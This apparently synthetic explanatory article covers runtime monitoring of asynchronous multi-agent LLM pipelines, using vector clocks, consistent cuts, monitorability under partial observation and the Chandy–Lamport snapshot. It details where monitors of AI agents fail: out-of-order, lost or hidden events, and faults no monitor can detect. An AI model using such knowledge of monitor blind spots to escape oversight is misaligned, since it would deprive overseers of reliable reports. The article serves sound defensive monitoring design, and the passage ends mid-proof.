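# Monitoring asynchronous multi-agent AI systems without a consistent view of their state

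## Concurrent agents, causal order and consistent states

A multi-agent AI system is a group of programs, called agents, that work on one task. In each agent, a language model chooses the actions, such as calling tools, editing files and sending messages to other agents. The agents and their tools together form a pipeline. A monitor is a separate program that observes the pipeline while it runs and reports whether a stated property holds, for example that no code enters the product before it has passed its tests. Computer scientists call this runtime verification. It is fairly simple when one program does one thing at a time and the monitor reads each step as it happens. When several agents act at once and their reports arrive late, the monitor has to combine information from different moments, and the result may not match any state the system was ever in.

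Bollig (2026), in *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows*, describes a coding pipeline in which this matters. An Orchestrator hands out a patch, that is, a proposed change to a program. A TestRunner runs the tests on it while a Security agent scans it for vulnerabilities. A Committer receives both results and decides whether to merge the patch into the main code. Suppose that every agent notifies a monitor of each step, and that the monitor writes the steps down in the order in which the notifications arrive. In a stripped-down run of this pipeline, the log might read:

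1. Orchestrator sends the patch to both reviewers
2. Security receives the patch
3. TestRunner receives the patch
4. Security sends "cleared"
5. Committer receives "passed"
6. Committer receives "cleared"
7. Committer merges
8. TestRunner sends "passed"

A monitor that checks the rule "no merge before a test pass" from top to bottom finds the merge on line 7 and the pass on line 8, and reports a violation. This is a false alarm, caused by a delay in the TestRunner's last notification. Line 5 shows that the log is out of order, since the Committer cannot receive a message before the TestRunner sends it. *Cross-organisational Process Mining from Message Logs* (2026) rejects logs in which a message is received before it is sent, because this cannot occur in a log that records the true order. But many logs list only changes of status, and without lines 5 and 6 this log would show no sign of the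 error.

Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, considered a central scheduler that grants a resource in the order requests arrive. One process sends the scheduler a request and then sends a message to a second process, which responds by sending the scheduler its own request. The second request can arrive first, in which case the scheduler grants it first even though it was sent later.

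Timestamps are reliable for ordering events only to the extent that the agents' clocks agree. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a reference architecture for distributed agents, notes that with skewed clocks an action can have an earlier timestamp than the policy decision it depended on. It therefore allows a timestamp to be an interval from t − ε to t + ε, where ε is the clock's uncertainty. If one event's interval ends before another's begins, their order is certain. If the intervals overlap, the order has to be determined from other evidence, such as the messages that passed between the agents.

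### Causal order

Lamport defined order without clocks. An event is one recorded step of one agent or tool, which can be a local action, a send or a receive. A run is asynchronous if no bound exists on how long a step or a message may take. This is the weakest possible assumption about timing. Babaoğlu and Marzullo argue in *Consistent Global States of Distributed Systems* (1993) that it is often the realistic one, because layers of software make delays unpredictable even when the hardware stays within its timing limits. For example, a test suite that takes two minutes today may take an hour tomorrow.

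The causal order, which Lamport named "happened before", is the smallest relation that satisfies three clauses:

1. If one agent performs event a and later event b, then a precedes b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a precedes b.
3. If a precedes b and b precedes c, then a precedes c.

One event precedes another if information could have passed from the first to the second, even if the first had no effect on the second. Two distinct events are concurrent if neither precedes the other. The causal past of an event is the set of all events that precede it.

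The relation orders some pairs of events but not others. In the pipeline, the TestRunner's pass precedes the merge because the Committer received the pass and then merged. The pass and the Security agent's clearance are concurrent. One happened first in physical time, but nothing the agents exchanged shows which. The real-time order ranks events by physical time, whether or not information passed between them, so it orders more pairs than the causal order does.

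### Vector clocks

Agents can record the causal order as they go. Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list with one counter per agent, all of them zero at the start. Babaoğlu and Marzullo give the rules:

- For a local action or a send, the agent adds one to its own counter.
- With each message, the sender includes its clock as it stands after the send.
- For a receive, the agent compares its own clock with the one in the message, keeps the larger value for each counter, and then adds one to its own counter.

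Write o, t, s and c for the events of the Orchestrator, TestRunner, Security agent and Committer, and list the counters in that order. The Orchestrator's two messages count as a single event, which Lamport's model permits. The eight events then have these clocks:

| Event | What happens | Clock (O, T, S, C) |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | Orchestrator sends the patch to both reviewers | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| t1 | TestRunner receives the patch | (1, 1, 0, 0) |
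| t2 | TestRunner sends "passed" | (1, 2, 0, 0) |
| s1 | Security receives the patch | (1, 0, 1, 0) |
| s2 | Security sends "cleared" | (1, 0, 2, 0) |
| c1 | Committer receives "passed" | (1, 2, 0, 1) |
| c2 | Committer receives "cleared" | (1, 2, 2, 2) |
| c3 | Committer merges | (1, 2, 2, 3) |

Just before c2, the Committer's clock is (1, 2, 0, 1), and the incoming message carries (1, 0, 2, 0). Taking the larger value for each entry gives (1, 2, 2, 1), and adding one to the Committer's own counter gives (1, 2, 2, 2). Each entry counts one agent's events in the causal past, with the event itself included in its own agent's count. At c2 the Committer could know of one Orchestrator event, two TestRunner events and two Security events.

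Event a precedes event b exactly when no counter of a exceeds the matching counter of b and at least one is smaller. So t2 precedes c3, but t2 and s2 are concurrent because t2 has the larger TestRunner counter and s2 has the larger Security counter.

Vector clocks can miss causal links that are not recorded as messages. Babaoğlu and Marzullo describe a steam pipe that ruptures. A sensor downstream reports the drop in pressure, a controller adds heat, and only then does the report of the rupture arrive, so the heat appears to have burst the pipe. The pipe itself carried the effect of the rupture to the sensor, and no message recorded it. Agents can affect other processes through files in the same way. In a test in *Agent-Warden* (2026), influence passed from an agent to a file and from the file to another process, and an application-level trace failed to connect the later write to the agent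 that had started the chain. If the TestRunner leaves its report in a shared folder and the Committer reads it there, and neither step is recorded, the vector clocks will show the write and the read as concurrent even though the read depended on the write.

### Cuts and global states

To check a property of the whole pipeline, a monitor needs the pipeline's global state, which is a list of one local state for each agent. A cut determines these local states by including each agent's events up to some point and excluding any later ones. A cut of the example run can therefore be written as four numbers, which count the events included from each agent. The cut (1, 2, 0, 0) contains o1, t1 and t2, and no events from Security or the Committer.

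A cut is consistent if it contains the causal past of each of its members. Put in terms of messages, it never contains a receipt without the matching send. (A send without its receipt is harmless; the message is in transit.)

Suppose the monitor asks each agent for its current status, and the requests take different amounts of time to arrive. The TestRunner answers just after t1 that tests are running. Security answers after s2, and the Committer answers after c3 that it has merged the patch. The monitor has assembled the cut (1, 1, 2, 3), which appears to show a serious breach that never happened: the patch is in the main code while its tests are still running. The cut is inconsistent because it contains c1, the receipt of "passed", but not t2, the sending of that message. In a similar example from Babaoğlu and Marzullo, a monitor polls three processes in this way and detects what they call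 a ghost deadlock. The processes appear to be waiting for each other in a circle, but no such deadlock exists. Polling more often makes the assembled state more recent but does not make it consistent, which is why snapshot algorithms exist.

A monitor can detect the fault from vector clocks without inspecting any messages. It compares the clocks at each agent's last event in the cut. The cut is consistent if and only if, for every agent i, no other agent's clock has a higher count for i than i's own clock does. In the example, the TestRunner's clock at t1 counts one TestRunner event, but the Committer's clock at c3 counts two, so the cut is inconsistent.

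A consistent cut may describe a state that never existed. The cut (1, 2, 0, 0), in which the tests have passed and Security has not yet received the patch, is consistent. So is (1, 0, 2, 0), in which Security has cleared the patch and the TestRunner has not yet received it. Each cut includes events the other lacks, and a run only adds events, so it cannot pass through both states. At least one of them never existed, and the clocks don't determine which.

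This is normal. The eight events allow 72 cuts, 15 of them consistent, and ten orders of execution that respect the causal order. Any one execution passes through nine states, counting the start, so at least six of the 15 consistent states never occurred. The log records at most one of the ten orders. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), on debugging multi-agent systems, likewise notes that dependencies between agents' events do not determine a unique execution, so its tool stores the observed order separately. A consistent cut describes a state the system could have been in, and concluding that the system was in that state requires a further assumption.

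### Verdicts

A monitor reports a verdict of satisfied, violated or not yet known. *Runtime Verification of Temporal Properties over Out-of-order Data Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2017) bases its method on a three-valued logic of this kind because messages to its monitors can arrive late or not at all. With only two values, a monitor would have to report one of them even when a missing message could change the verdict.

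A monitor is sound if it reports only real violations, and complete if it reports all of them. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a monitor that never reports anything is sound and one that always reports a violation is complete. Achieving both is harder. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of agents' plans. It found no approach that combined soundness and completeness with scalability, a faithful link between formal rules and their meaning, and agents that still get their work done.

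### Four defects in a monitor's view

A monitor's view is everything it has received so far. This view can differ from the run in four ways, which cause different problems.

**Late events.** If notifications arrive in a proper order but slowly, the monitor holds a consistent state that is out of date. It reports violations late, but it can correctly answer "not yet known" in the meantime. It makes an error if it assumes that an event hasn't happened because no notification has arrived. For example, the Committer may have merged before the monitor receives the merge notification, so a verdict of "satisfied" based on the missing notification may already be false when the monitor issues it.

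**Events in the wrong order.** When a monitor sees events in the wrong order, it can miss violations or report ones that didn't happen, as in the false alarm at the start of this section. In *Mine Locally, Verify Globally*, Kekatos, Bruto da Costa and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in network logs from 21 receivers on four continents, each of which started its clock at zero. For one rule, they calculated how often a packet of one kind follows a packet of another kind within four seconds. The correct figure was 11.64%, but it rose to 91.59% when they merged the logs on a single time axis, because a packet at one receiver now seemed to follow a packet on another continent. In synthetic data, they also shifted timestamps at random by up to the length of the rule's time window. The share of matches rose from 0 to 24.8% in one trace, where the evidence had been just outside the window,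 and fell from 100% to 43.3% in another, where it had been just inside.

A monitor can use vector clocks to put events that arrive out of order into an order consistent with causality. Babaoğlu and Marzullo's monitor counts how many events it has accepted from each agent. It accepts a new event from agent j only if that event is the next one from j and the monitor has already accepted, from every other agent, at least as many events as the new event's clock shows for that agent. In the log above, c1 arrives with the clock (1, 2, 0, 1), which requires two TestRunner events, when the monitor has accepted only one. The monitor holds c1, and then c2 and c3, until t2 arrives. This prevents the false alarm but delays the monitor. The resulting order is one of the ten possible orders, but may not be the real one.

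**Missing events.** That repair assumes that every notification arrives eventually. If the one for t2 never does, the monitor holds back c1, c2 and c3 forever, because an asynchronous run puts no limit on delays and the monitor can never conclude that t2 is missing rather than late. A monitor that carries on despite missing events can report false violations or miss real ones, as *Optimal Runtime Verification of Finite State Properties over Lossy Event Streams* (2020) points out. Which error occurs depends on the lost event's role in the rule. Without t2 in the record, "no merge before a pass" appears violated when it was not. Without c3, a merge that did break the rule goes unnoticed. Kekatos and colleagues prove that where a rule requires only that certain events be present, loss can remove a detection but never create one. When they dropped half of all events at random, about half of the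 detections survived, because the event that triggered the rule had to arrive but the supporting events had many substitutes.

A monitor can miss events for several reasons. A component may be unreachable for a time, and *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu, 2019) observes that the monitor then cannot learn what the component did in that period. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes how a tool may start another process or open an undeclared file, and a record of agents and tool calls may not show these effects. The record may also be too short. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) studied 45 real coding-agent sessions and found that 48.1% of the transcript data lay beyond the 2 MiB that a bounded replay would cover. In the same sessions, 40 of 3,548 file changes were requests that never succeeded. A monitor that received the requests but missed their outcomes would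 count all 40 as done.

**A record can leave out fields that the property depends on**, even when every event arrives in order and on time. If the TestRunner's notification contains "passed" but not the version of the patch, a monitor cannot check that the Committer merged the version that passed. Records of agents often omit such content on purpose. Khan and K S's system keeps prompts, messages, commands and tool output out of its record by default. They had good reason to do this, since 1,326 raw records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions, contained what looked like passwords or access keys.

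A missing small field can matter as much as a missing large one. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that sends the same payment instruction twice. A transcript may show two requests and two responses without showing whether the payment ran twice or one payment left two traces. *AgentTriage* (2026), a system for diagnosing security incidents, uses an identifier for each call to match attempts with results even when the calls finish out of order. When the evidence for a question is absent, it outputs "Insufficient Trace", which is the right response to a missing field because waiting will not supply it.

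### Runs that look the same

All four defects cause harm in the same way, by making different runs produce the same view. If two runs look the same to a monitor, it must give them the same verdict. *Distributed LTL Synthesis under Arbitrary Message Adversaries* (2026) states this principle for any process in a distributed system and adds that it holds even when the two histories call for different behaviour.

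The rule "the TestRunner must not report a pass before Security has received the patch" is broken in run A, where the real order begins o1, t1, t2, s1, but kept in run B, where it begins o1, s1, t1, t2. Both runs have the same eight events with the same vector clocks, and because delays have no bound, the notifications can also reach the monitor in the same order. The monitor then cannot tell the runs apart. If it reports a violation, it is unsound, because the report is false in run B. If it does not, it is incomplete, because it misses the violation in run A. This holds for any monitor, since the argument assumes nothing about how the monitor works.

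*Notes on Theory of Distributed Systems* (2020) calls this kind of argument the main tool for proving impossibility in the field. The argument can also be extended to runs that look nothing alike, as *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems* (2025), a retrospective on the work of Nancy Lynch, describes. The proof takes two runs in which a group of processes must reach opposite decisions and connects them by a chain of runs, such that some working process cannot distinguish each run from the next. That process must make the same decision in both runs, and so must the other working processes, because they all have to agree. The decision therefore stays the same along the entire chain, which contradicts the requirement that it differ at the two ends.

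The principle assumes that the monitor is deterministic, as *Silence* (2018) makes explicit for the processes in its model. A monitor built on a language model may return different verdicts on the same input, but this does not help it distinguish two runs that give it the same view. Each verdict has the same probability in both runs, so the variation carries no information about which run took place.

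*Silence* also reverses the principle to define knowledge as whatever is true in every run that fits a process's view. A sound monitor may therefore report a violation only when every run that fits its view contains one. A complete monitor must report a violation whenever some run that fits its view contains one, even if others do not. A monitor can be both sound and complete only if no view fits both a run that violates the property and a run that satisfies it. Where such a view exists, the designer can record more so that the two runs produce different views, or find an assumption that rules one of them out, such as a bound on delays.

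## Which properties a monitor with a partial view can decide

Suppose the TestRunner reports passes for patches it never properly tested, because its test environment has silently broken. No notification records the break, so a monitor can only infer it from the events it sees. Whether it can do so depends on the property, the system and which events the monitor can see. Even a monitor that sees every event in the order it happened has a limit, because at any moment it has seen only a finite part of a run that may go on forever.

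### Safety and liveness

Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, treat a run as an infinite sequence of states. (A run that ends repeats its last state forever.) A property is a set of runs, namely the ones that satisfy it. They define two kinds:

- P is a safety property if every run outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states has some continuation that puts the whole run in P.

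Informally, a safety property requires that something bad never happens, and a liveness property requires that something good eventually does. A bad prefix is a finite beginning of an execution that violates the property however the execution continues. For the rule "no merge before a test pass", any sequence in which the merge comes first is a bad prefix. "The tests eventually finish" has no bad prefixes, because tests that are still running may finish later.

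Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety property contains every run that has no bad prefix for P. The liveness property contains the runs in P plus all runs that have a bad prefix. A run in both has no bad prefix, so it must be in P. For example, in "the patch stays out of the main code until it passes, and it does eventually pass", the first clause is the safety part and the second is the liveness part. A monitor can watch for violations of the safety part even if it can never report a violation of the liveness part.

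### Verdicts and monitorability

In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor's verdict by considering every possible continuation of what it has seen. The verdict is "violated" if no continuation satisfies the property, "satisfied" if every continuation does, and "not yet known" otherwise. For the property "no merge before a test pass" on a single patch, the verdict starts as "not yet known". It changes to "violated" if the merge comes first, and to "satisfied" if the pass comes first, because no later event can then break the rule. Both verdicts are final, and the monitor gives each one at the earliest event that determines it.

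A property is monitorable if, after any finite observation, some continuation can still lead to a definite verdict. Diekert and Muscholl (2012), in *On distributed monitoring of asynchronous systems*, credit the notion to Pnueli and Zaks. Bollig (2026), in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, calls an observation "ugly" if no verdict can follow it, so a monitorable property is one with no ugly observations.

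Every safety property is monitorable. To prove this, let u be whatever the monitor has seen so far.

1. If every continuation of u satisfies the property, the verdict is already "satisfied".
2. Otherwise, u has a continuation w such that the whole run uw violates the property.
3. Because the property is a safety property, uw has a bad prefix x.
4. If x is no longer than u, then u is itself a bad prefix and the verdict is already "violated". If x is longer, the verdict becomes "violated" once the run has continued from u to the end of x.

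This guarantees only that a verdict remains possible. For example, a monitor for the rule "never merge an untested patch" will stay at "not yet known" forever if the pipeline never breaks the rule.

Some properties that are not safety properties are also monitorable. "The tests eventually finish" is a liveness property, but a monitor can report "satisfied" when they finish. It is also a co-safety property, meaning that whenever it holds, a finite part of the run is enough to show that it does. Bauer and colleagues show that all safety and co-safety properties are monitorable, as are some others.

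### Four requirements

The table applies these definitions to four requirements for a pipeline, still assuming that the monitor sees everything in order.

| Requirement | Kind | Monitorable? | Definite verdict available |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deployment without approval | Safety | Yes | Violated |
| Every alert eventually gets an answer | Liveness | No | None |
| Every alert gets an answer within ten minutes | Safety | Yes, with a clock | Violated |
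| No secret influences a public message | Property of a set of runs | Not from one run | None from one run |

The approval rule is the easy one to check because the first deployment without an earlier approval completes a bad prefix, and the monitor only has to record which approvals it has observed.

The second requirement is an example of what Alpern and Schneider call guaranteed service. After any finite observation, the pipeline may still answer every open alert and every later one, so the verdict cannot be "violated", even if an alert has been open for a year. A new alert may also arrive and wait forever, so the verdict cannot be "satisfied" either. Every finite observation is therefore ugly, because no further observation can lead to either verdict.

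Adding a specific deadline to the requirement that alerts be answered turns it into a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo a missed deadline. Requiring only that there be some limit on how long answers take is still a liveness property, because any finite set of delays is compatible with some limit.

The violation is now the absence of an event, so a monitor that acts only when it receives an event may react far too late. Bollig gives the example of a system that produces an event before time 1 if it has a fault, and otherwise produces nothing until after time 100. If no event has arrived by time 1, a monitor with a timer can conclude that no fault has occurred, but a monitor without one has to wait for the next event, after time 100. Notifications may also be delayed, so the monitor might not learn until minute twelve that the pipeline answered an alert in minute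 nine. If notifications take at most two minutes and carry accurate timestamps, the monitor can safely report a violation after twelve minutes of silence. If delays have no bound, it can never infer a violation from silence alone.

The fourth requirement differs from the others because it compares two runs. Non-interference, as computer scientists call it, requires that two runs that differ only in the secret have the same public messages. Suppose a support agent with access to confidential customer files writes "we cannot offer you a refund". It may write this to everyone who asks, or it may have written it because of a note in this customer's file. The recorded run can be identical in both cases, so even a monitor that sees all of it cannot tell whether the secret affected the message. To find out, the monitor would need another run in which the file was different.

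A property in Alpern and Schneider's sense classifies each run as good or bad on its own. Non-interference classifies sets of runs, which makes it a hyperproperty. If the agents were deterministic, two runs that differ only in the secret could at least prove a violation. But a language model may word its answer differently on the same input, so a difference between the two runs need not come from the secret. Influence tracking avoids this problem by checking a stricter condition on a single run, based on which data could have reached each message.

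Bollig's notes cover a related requirement called opacity, under which an observer must never be able to know that a secret event has occurred. Every run with the secret event must therefore look the same to the observer as some run without it. Given a finite-state model of the system, an algorithm can check for opacity before the system runs. If the observer also sees exact times, the problem becomes undecidable, so no algorithm can solve it for every system.

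### Inferring a hidden fault

Now let the monitor lose sight of some events. Bollig illustrates what happens with four small systems. At each step, the monitor may see a signal p, a signal r, or nothing. It never sees the fault e. For the broken test environment, read p as a routine status message from the TestRunner, r as an error message and e as the break. In all four systems a healthy run shows p forever. They differ in what happens when there is a fault:

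| System | A run with a fault | Can the monitor infer the fault? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | p, …, p, (p and e), p, r, r, r, … | Yes | Two steps |
| S2 | p, …, p, (p and e), p, p, p, … | Never | – |
| S3 | p, …, p, (e alone), p, p, p, … | Yes | None |
| S4 | p, …, p, (p and e), p, …, p, r, r, … | Yes | No bound |

In S1, error messages (r) appear only in runs with a fault, so the first r proves that the fault has occurred. In S2, the monitor sees p at every step whether or not there is a fault, so no monitor can detect the fault, however much computing power it has.

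In S3, the monitor can detect the fault because the status message is missing at the step where the fault occurs. This inference requires an assumption that Bollig calls synchronous observation, under which the monitor registers every step, including those where it observes nothing. In Bollig's asynchronous variant, the monitor registers only steps where it observes something, so it misses the empty step and cannot tell S3 from S2. This matters for agent pipelines, where a missing message may just be late. One remedy is for the TestRunner to number its steps and include the number in each status message, so that a jump from 5 to 7 reveals the empty step.

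In S4, the TestRunner may send any finite number of routine messages after a fault before it sends the first error message. The monitor will eventually detect every fault, because the model contains no run in which p continues forever after one. But detection can take arbitrarily long. For any number of steps D, some faulty run shows p for more than D steps after the fault, and during those steps the monitor cannot distinguish it from a healthy run. Even after a million routine messages, the monitor cannot rule out a fault at the second one.

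Detection is certain in S4 only because we assume that the error message eventually appears. This is a liveness assumption about the TestRunner, and no finite observation can confirm it. If the TestRunner could send routine messages forever, some faults would be as invisible as in S2. Bollig notes that in finite-state systems without such an assumption, detection that is certain also has a fixed bound, unlike in S4. This is because a faulty run and a healthy run that look alike for long enough must return to the same pair of states. They could then repeat that loop forever, and the monitor would never detect the fault.

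The delay also determines whether a monitor can ever confirm that no fault has occurred. Bollig proves that a single monitor can detect every fault within D steps if and only if, in a healthy run, it can always confirm that no fault had occurred up to D steps ago. In S1, a monitor that has just observed p can confirm that no fault occurred two or more steps earlier, because r would have appeared by now. In S4, it can never confirm this for any past step, so a deployment that waits for proof of a healthy test environment would wait forever.

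A designer can check before the system runs whether a monitor has bounded detection, meaning that it detects every fault within D steps. Detection fails exactly when two possible runs, one with a fault at some step k and one with no fault through step k + D, look the same to the monitor through step k + D. An algorithm can search for such a pair in polynomial time by simulating two copies of the system side by side. A similar comparison shows whether a gate's observations are sufficient, though a gate has to decide before the action takes effect.

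### Verdicts from knowledge

The monitor in these examples relies on a model of the system as well as on its observations. It can treat r as proof of a fault only because the model says that r never appears without one. Bollig builds this into the definition of a verdict. The monitor considers every run that the model allows and that fits what it has observed so far. The verdict is:

- "satisfied" if the property holds in all of these runs;
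- "violated" if it holds in none of them;
- "not yet known" otherwise.

Bauer and colleagues' definition covers only uncertainty about the future. The definition here also covers uncertainty about the past, since the monitor may not know which events have already happened. The two definitions agree if the monitor sees everything and the model allows every sequence of events.

To compute the verdict, the monitor keeps a list of all the states the system could be in. After each observation, it removes the states that don't fit the observation and adds those the system could have moved to. It reports a verdict once the verdict is the same for every remaining state. The monitor can become large, because a model with n states can require it to distinguish up to 2ⁿ such lists.

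A model of the system can let a monitor reach verdicts that it could not reach from observation alone. In another of Bollig's examples, the system produces either one r or one error, and then never produces either again. A monitor with this model can report that "no error ever occurs" is satisfied as soon as it observes r. Without the model, no monitor could report this, because an error might always come later.

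But a partial view can also prevent verdicts that a full view would guarantee. "The fault never occurs" is a safety property, so it is monitorable with a full view. In S2, a monitor that sees only p can never reach a verdict on it. **The theorem that every safety property is monitorable therefore fails once events are hidden.** Whether a property is monitorable then also depends on the system and the monitor's view.

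Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide the question for any finite-state model and any property written in the notes' temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time and knowledge. The algorithm builds one monitor that recognises when the property certainly holds and another that recognises when it certainly fails. It runs both on every observation the system can produce and checks that a verdict can still be reached from every combination of states. There are finitely many combinations, so this is a search through a finite graph.

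Deciding whether a property is monitorable can take a great deal of computation. Diekert and Muscholl show that the problem is PSPACE-hard even for a monitor that sees everything. For properties with exact timing, Bollig's notes include a proof that no algorithm can decide monitorability for all timed automata, which are finite-state machines with clocks. An algorithm can still decide whether a monitor can detect a fault within a fixed time.

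All these guarantees depend on the model being right. If the TestRunner can also send an error message because of a network failure, the monitor for S1 will raise false alarms. If some faults produce no error message, the monitor will miss them. This is a serious limitation for agents built on language models, since it's hard to write down in advance everything such an agent might do.

### Several monitors with different views

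Pipelines often have several monitors that each see different events. Bollig's notes are about when at least one monitor can detect a fault from its own observations. A single monitor can detect faults within a bound if and only if it can confirm their absence, but with several monitors, either can be possible without the other.

In an example system with two monitors, exactly one of three things happens at the first step: monitor 1 receives a signal, monitor 2 receives a signal, or a hidden fault occurs. Nothing happens after that. A monitor that receives a signal can immediately rule out a fault. If there is a fault, neither monitor receives a signal, and neither can rule out that the other did. Neither can ever detect the fault alone, although they could detect it immediately by combining their observations.

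In a second system, a fault occurs after some delay, and exactly one of the two monitors then receives a signal, which tells it that the fault has occurred. Before the fault, neither monitor can confirm that no fault has occurred, because the other may already have received the signal. It is therefore not enough to run several monitors separately and raise an alarm when any one of them does, since some faults only become visible when the monitors combine what they have seen.

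Diekert and Muscholl study monitoring by the system's own processes, which learn about each other only through actions they perform together. Such monitors can detect a violation only if it shows in the causal past of a single event. "No two consecutive joint actions" meets this condition, because both processes take part in every joint action and can remember the last one. "No a in parallel with a b", where a and b belong to different processes, fails it, because neither process learns of both events if the two never act together again. For a broad class of properties, they give a procedure that decides whether local monitoring is possible and, if so, constructs the monitor.

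### Guessing the missing events

When a monitor detects that it has missed an event, it can track the possible events. *Exploiting Probabilistic Trace Expressions for Decentralized Runtime Verification with Gaps* (Ancona, Ferrando and Mascardi, 2022) applies this to messages between agents. The monitors use a protocol that lists the messages allowed at each point, with their probabilities. When a monitor registers a gap, it opens one branch for every message the protocol allows there. When it next observes a message clearly, it drops the branches that do not permit that message and sends the other monitors the possibilities it has ruled out.

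In one example, the first message is missing. Under the protocol, it was either message 1 from Alice to Bob, with probability 0.7, or message 4 from Alice to Dave, with probability 0.3. Bob then sends message 2 to Charlie. The protocol allows this only after message 1, so Bob's monitor infers that the missing message was message 1 and sends this result to the other monitors. Dave's monitor can then rule out message 4.

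The monitors can miss violations because they fill gaps by assuming that the agents followed the protocol. If the missing message was really message 4, and Bob then sent message 2 by mistake, the monitors would reach the same conclusion and miss the violation. They report a violation only when no branch is left, which may happen much later or never. Ancona and colleagues suggest dropping branches whose probability falls below a threshold. This would speed up detection but also cause false alarms whenever agents did unlikely things that the protocol allows.

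The experiments measured speed, not the accuracy of the guesses. The simulated runs consisted entirely of gaps, which is the worst case because the monitors can never drop a branch. For the largest protocol in the table, a single central monitor took 1,727 seconds and the distributed monitors took 2.9 seconds. The central monitor has to consider every way independent parts of the protocol could interleave, while each distributed monitor follows only its own part.

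The method also assumes that each gap stands for exactly one event and that all monitors register the gap at the same time. Ancona and colleagues call the second assumption a serious limitation. An asynchronous pipeline does not satisfy this assumption, which is close to the one that makes S3 work.

### Asking other monitors

Monitors can also request missing information from each other. *Runtime Verification with Rational Multi-Monitors* (Catta, Ferrando and Malvone, 2025) proposes monitors that select what to request and what to offer in return, given that each exchange carries a penalty. Its example is a smart home with three monitors. The first observes the coffee machine, gas valve and oven. The second observes whether the tenants are asleep, in the bathroom or at home. The third observes the washing machine and whether it is daytime. To check that the gas valve is never open while the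 tenants sleep, the first monitor needs information from the second.

An ordinary three-valued monitor with a partial view can give a wrong verdict because it treats anything it cannot observe as false. In one test run, the tenants were awake and in the bathroom, and the rule required the coffee machine to be on. The machine was on, but the monitor checking the rule could not observe the kitchen and reported a violation. Catta and colleagues therefore use six verdicts, which distinguish cases the run has not yet settled from cases where the monitor lacks the information to decide. With these verdicts, the same monitor no longer reported a violation.

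The monitors exchange information in rounds:

1. Each monitor works out which facts its rules require and which of them it cannot see. It requests as many as its budget allows.
2. A coordinating program checks whether there is a set of trades that gives every monitor what it asked for. Monitors trade one fact for another, so both sides have to gain.
3. If such trades exist, the monitors share those facts for a fixed number of events, and each then checks its own rules.
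4. Monitors that have reached a final verdict stop. The others start a new round.

In a test with 10,000 randomly generated rules, the sharing monitors reached a defined verdict on 9,020 and standard monitors on 5,760, though random rules may not resemble the ones people write for real systems. Catta and colleagues prove that their method is sound for both "satisfied" and "violated" verdicts, but it is not complete.

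The exchange works in the smart-home example because each monitor's record has one entry for every step of the whole system, with an empty entry when the monitor saw nothing. The monitors can then combine their records step by step. Agents in an asynchronous pipeline have no common count of steps, so their monitors might take "the gas valve is open" from one moment and "the tenants are asleep" from another. Combining them can produce a dangerous state that never existed, as polling did in the coding pipeline. To pool observations safely, monitors need a way to make sure that the observations belong to one consistent cut.

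## The Chandy–Lamport snapshot and what it can check

Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), describe an algorithm that records a consistent cut while the system keeps running. It is useful when a monitor needs an accurate total but can't stop the agents. Suppose agents A, B and C hold budgets of 50, 30 and 20 dollars and transfer money by sending each other messages. A transfer doesn't create or destroy money, so the total should always be 100 dollars, and a monitor has to check this.

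Polling the agents in turn can give the wrong total. A reports 50 dollars and then sends 10 to B. B receives the money and reports 40, and C reports 20. The monitor gets a total of 110 because it counted the same 10 dollars at both A and B. The cut is inconsistent because it includes B receiving the transfer but not A sending it.

Even a consistent cut can give the wrong total if the monitor looks only at the agents. Suppose A reports after sending the 10 dollars and B reports before receiving them. The balances are then 40, 30 and 20, which add up to only 90 because the other 10 dollars are in a message on its way to B. Chandy and Lamport therefore make channels part of the global state. A channel carries messages in one direction from one agent to another. Its state is the list of messages sent but not yet received.

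### The marker algorithm

The agents separate old messages from new ones with markers, which are special messages that carry no money and don't affect the agents' work. There are three rules:

1. Any agent can start the snapshot. It records its own state and then sends a marker on each outgoing channel before it sends anything else there.
2. When an agent that has not yet recorded its state receives a marker, it records its state, records the channel that delivered the marker as empty, and sends markers on its own outgoing channels in the same way.
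3. Once an agent has recorded its state, it also records every message that arrives on each remaining incoming channel, until a marker arrives there. These messages were in transit.

The snapshot is complete when every agent has received a marker on every incoming channel. The agents then send their records to the monitor. In the run below, A starts the snapshot.

| Step | What happens | Balances of A, B, C | In transit | What the agents record |
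|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A starts the snapshot and sends markers to B and C | 50, 30, 20 | – | A holds 50 |
| 2 | A sends 10 to B, behind the marker | 40, 30, 20 | 10 | – |
| 3 | C, which has not received a marker, sends 5 to A | 40, 30, 15 | 10 and 5 | – |
| 4 | A receives the 5 from C | 45, 30, 15 | 10 | 5 in transit from C to A |
| 5 | B receives A's marker and sends markers to A and C | 45, 30, 15 | 10 | B holds 30; nothing in transit from A to B |
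| 6 | B receives the 10 from A | 45, 40, 15 | – | – |
| 7 | C receives A's marker and sends markers to A and B | 45, 40, 15 | – | C holds 15; nothing in transit from A to C |
| 8 | The other four markers arrive | 45, 40, 15 | – | Nothing else in transit |

The recorded balances are 50, 30 and 15, and the recorded message contains 5, so the total is 100. The transfer of 10 dollars no longer causes an error because the marker was ahead of it in the channel, so B recorded its balance before the money arrived. The 5 dollars left C before C recorded its balance and reached A after A recorded its own. Neither balance includes them, but A recorded them as a message in transit.

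### A state that may never have occurred

The system in this run was never in the recorded state. A held 50 dollars only at the start, when C still had 20, but the snapshot shows A with 50 and C with 15. Chandy and Lamport's theorem guarantees something weaker. One state is reachable from another if the system could get there through some sequence of events. The theorem has two parts:

- The recorded state is reachable from the state in which the algorithm started.
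- The state in which the algorithm ended is reachable from the recorded state.

The proof reorders the run. Call an event early if it happens before its agent records its state, and late otherwise.

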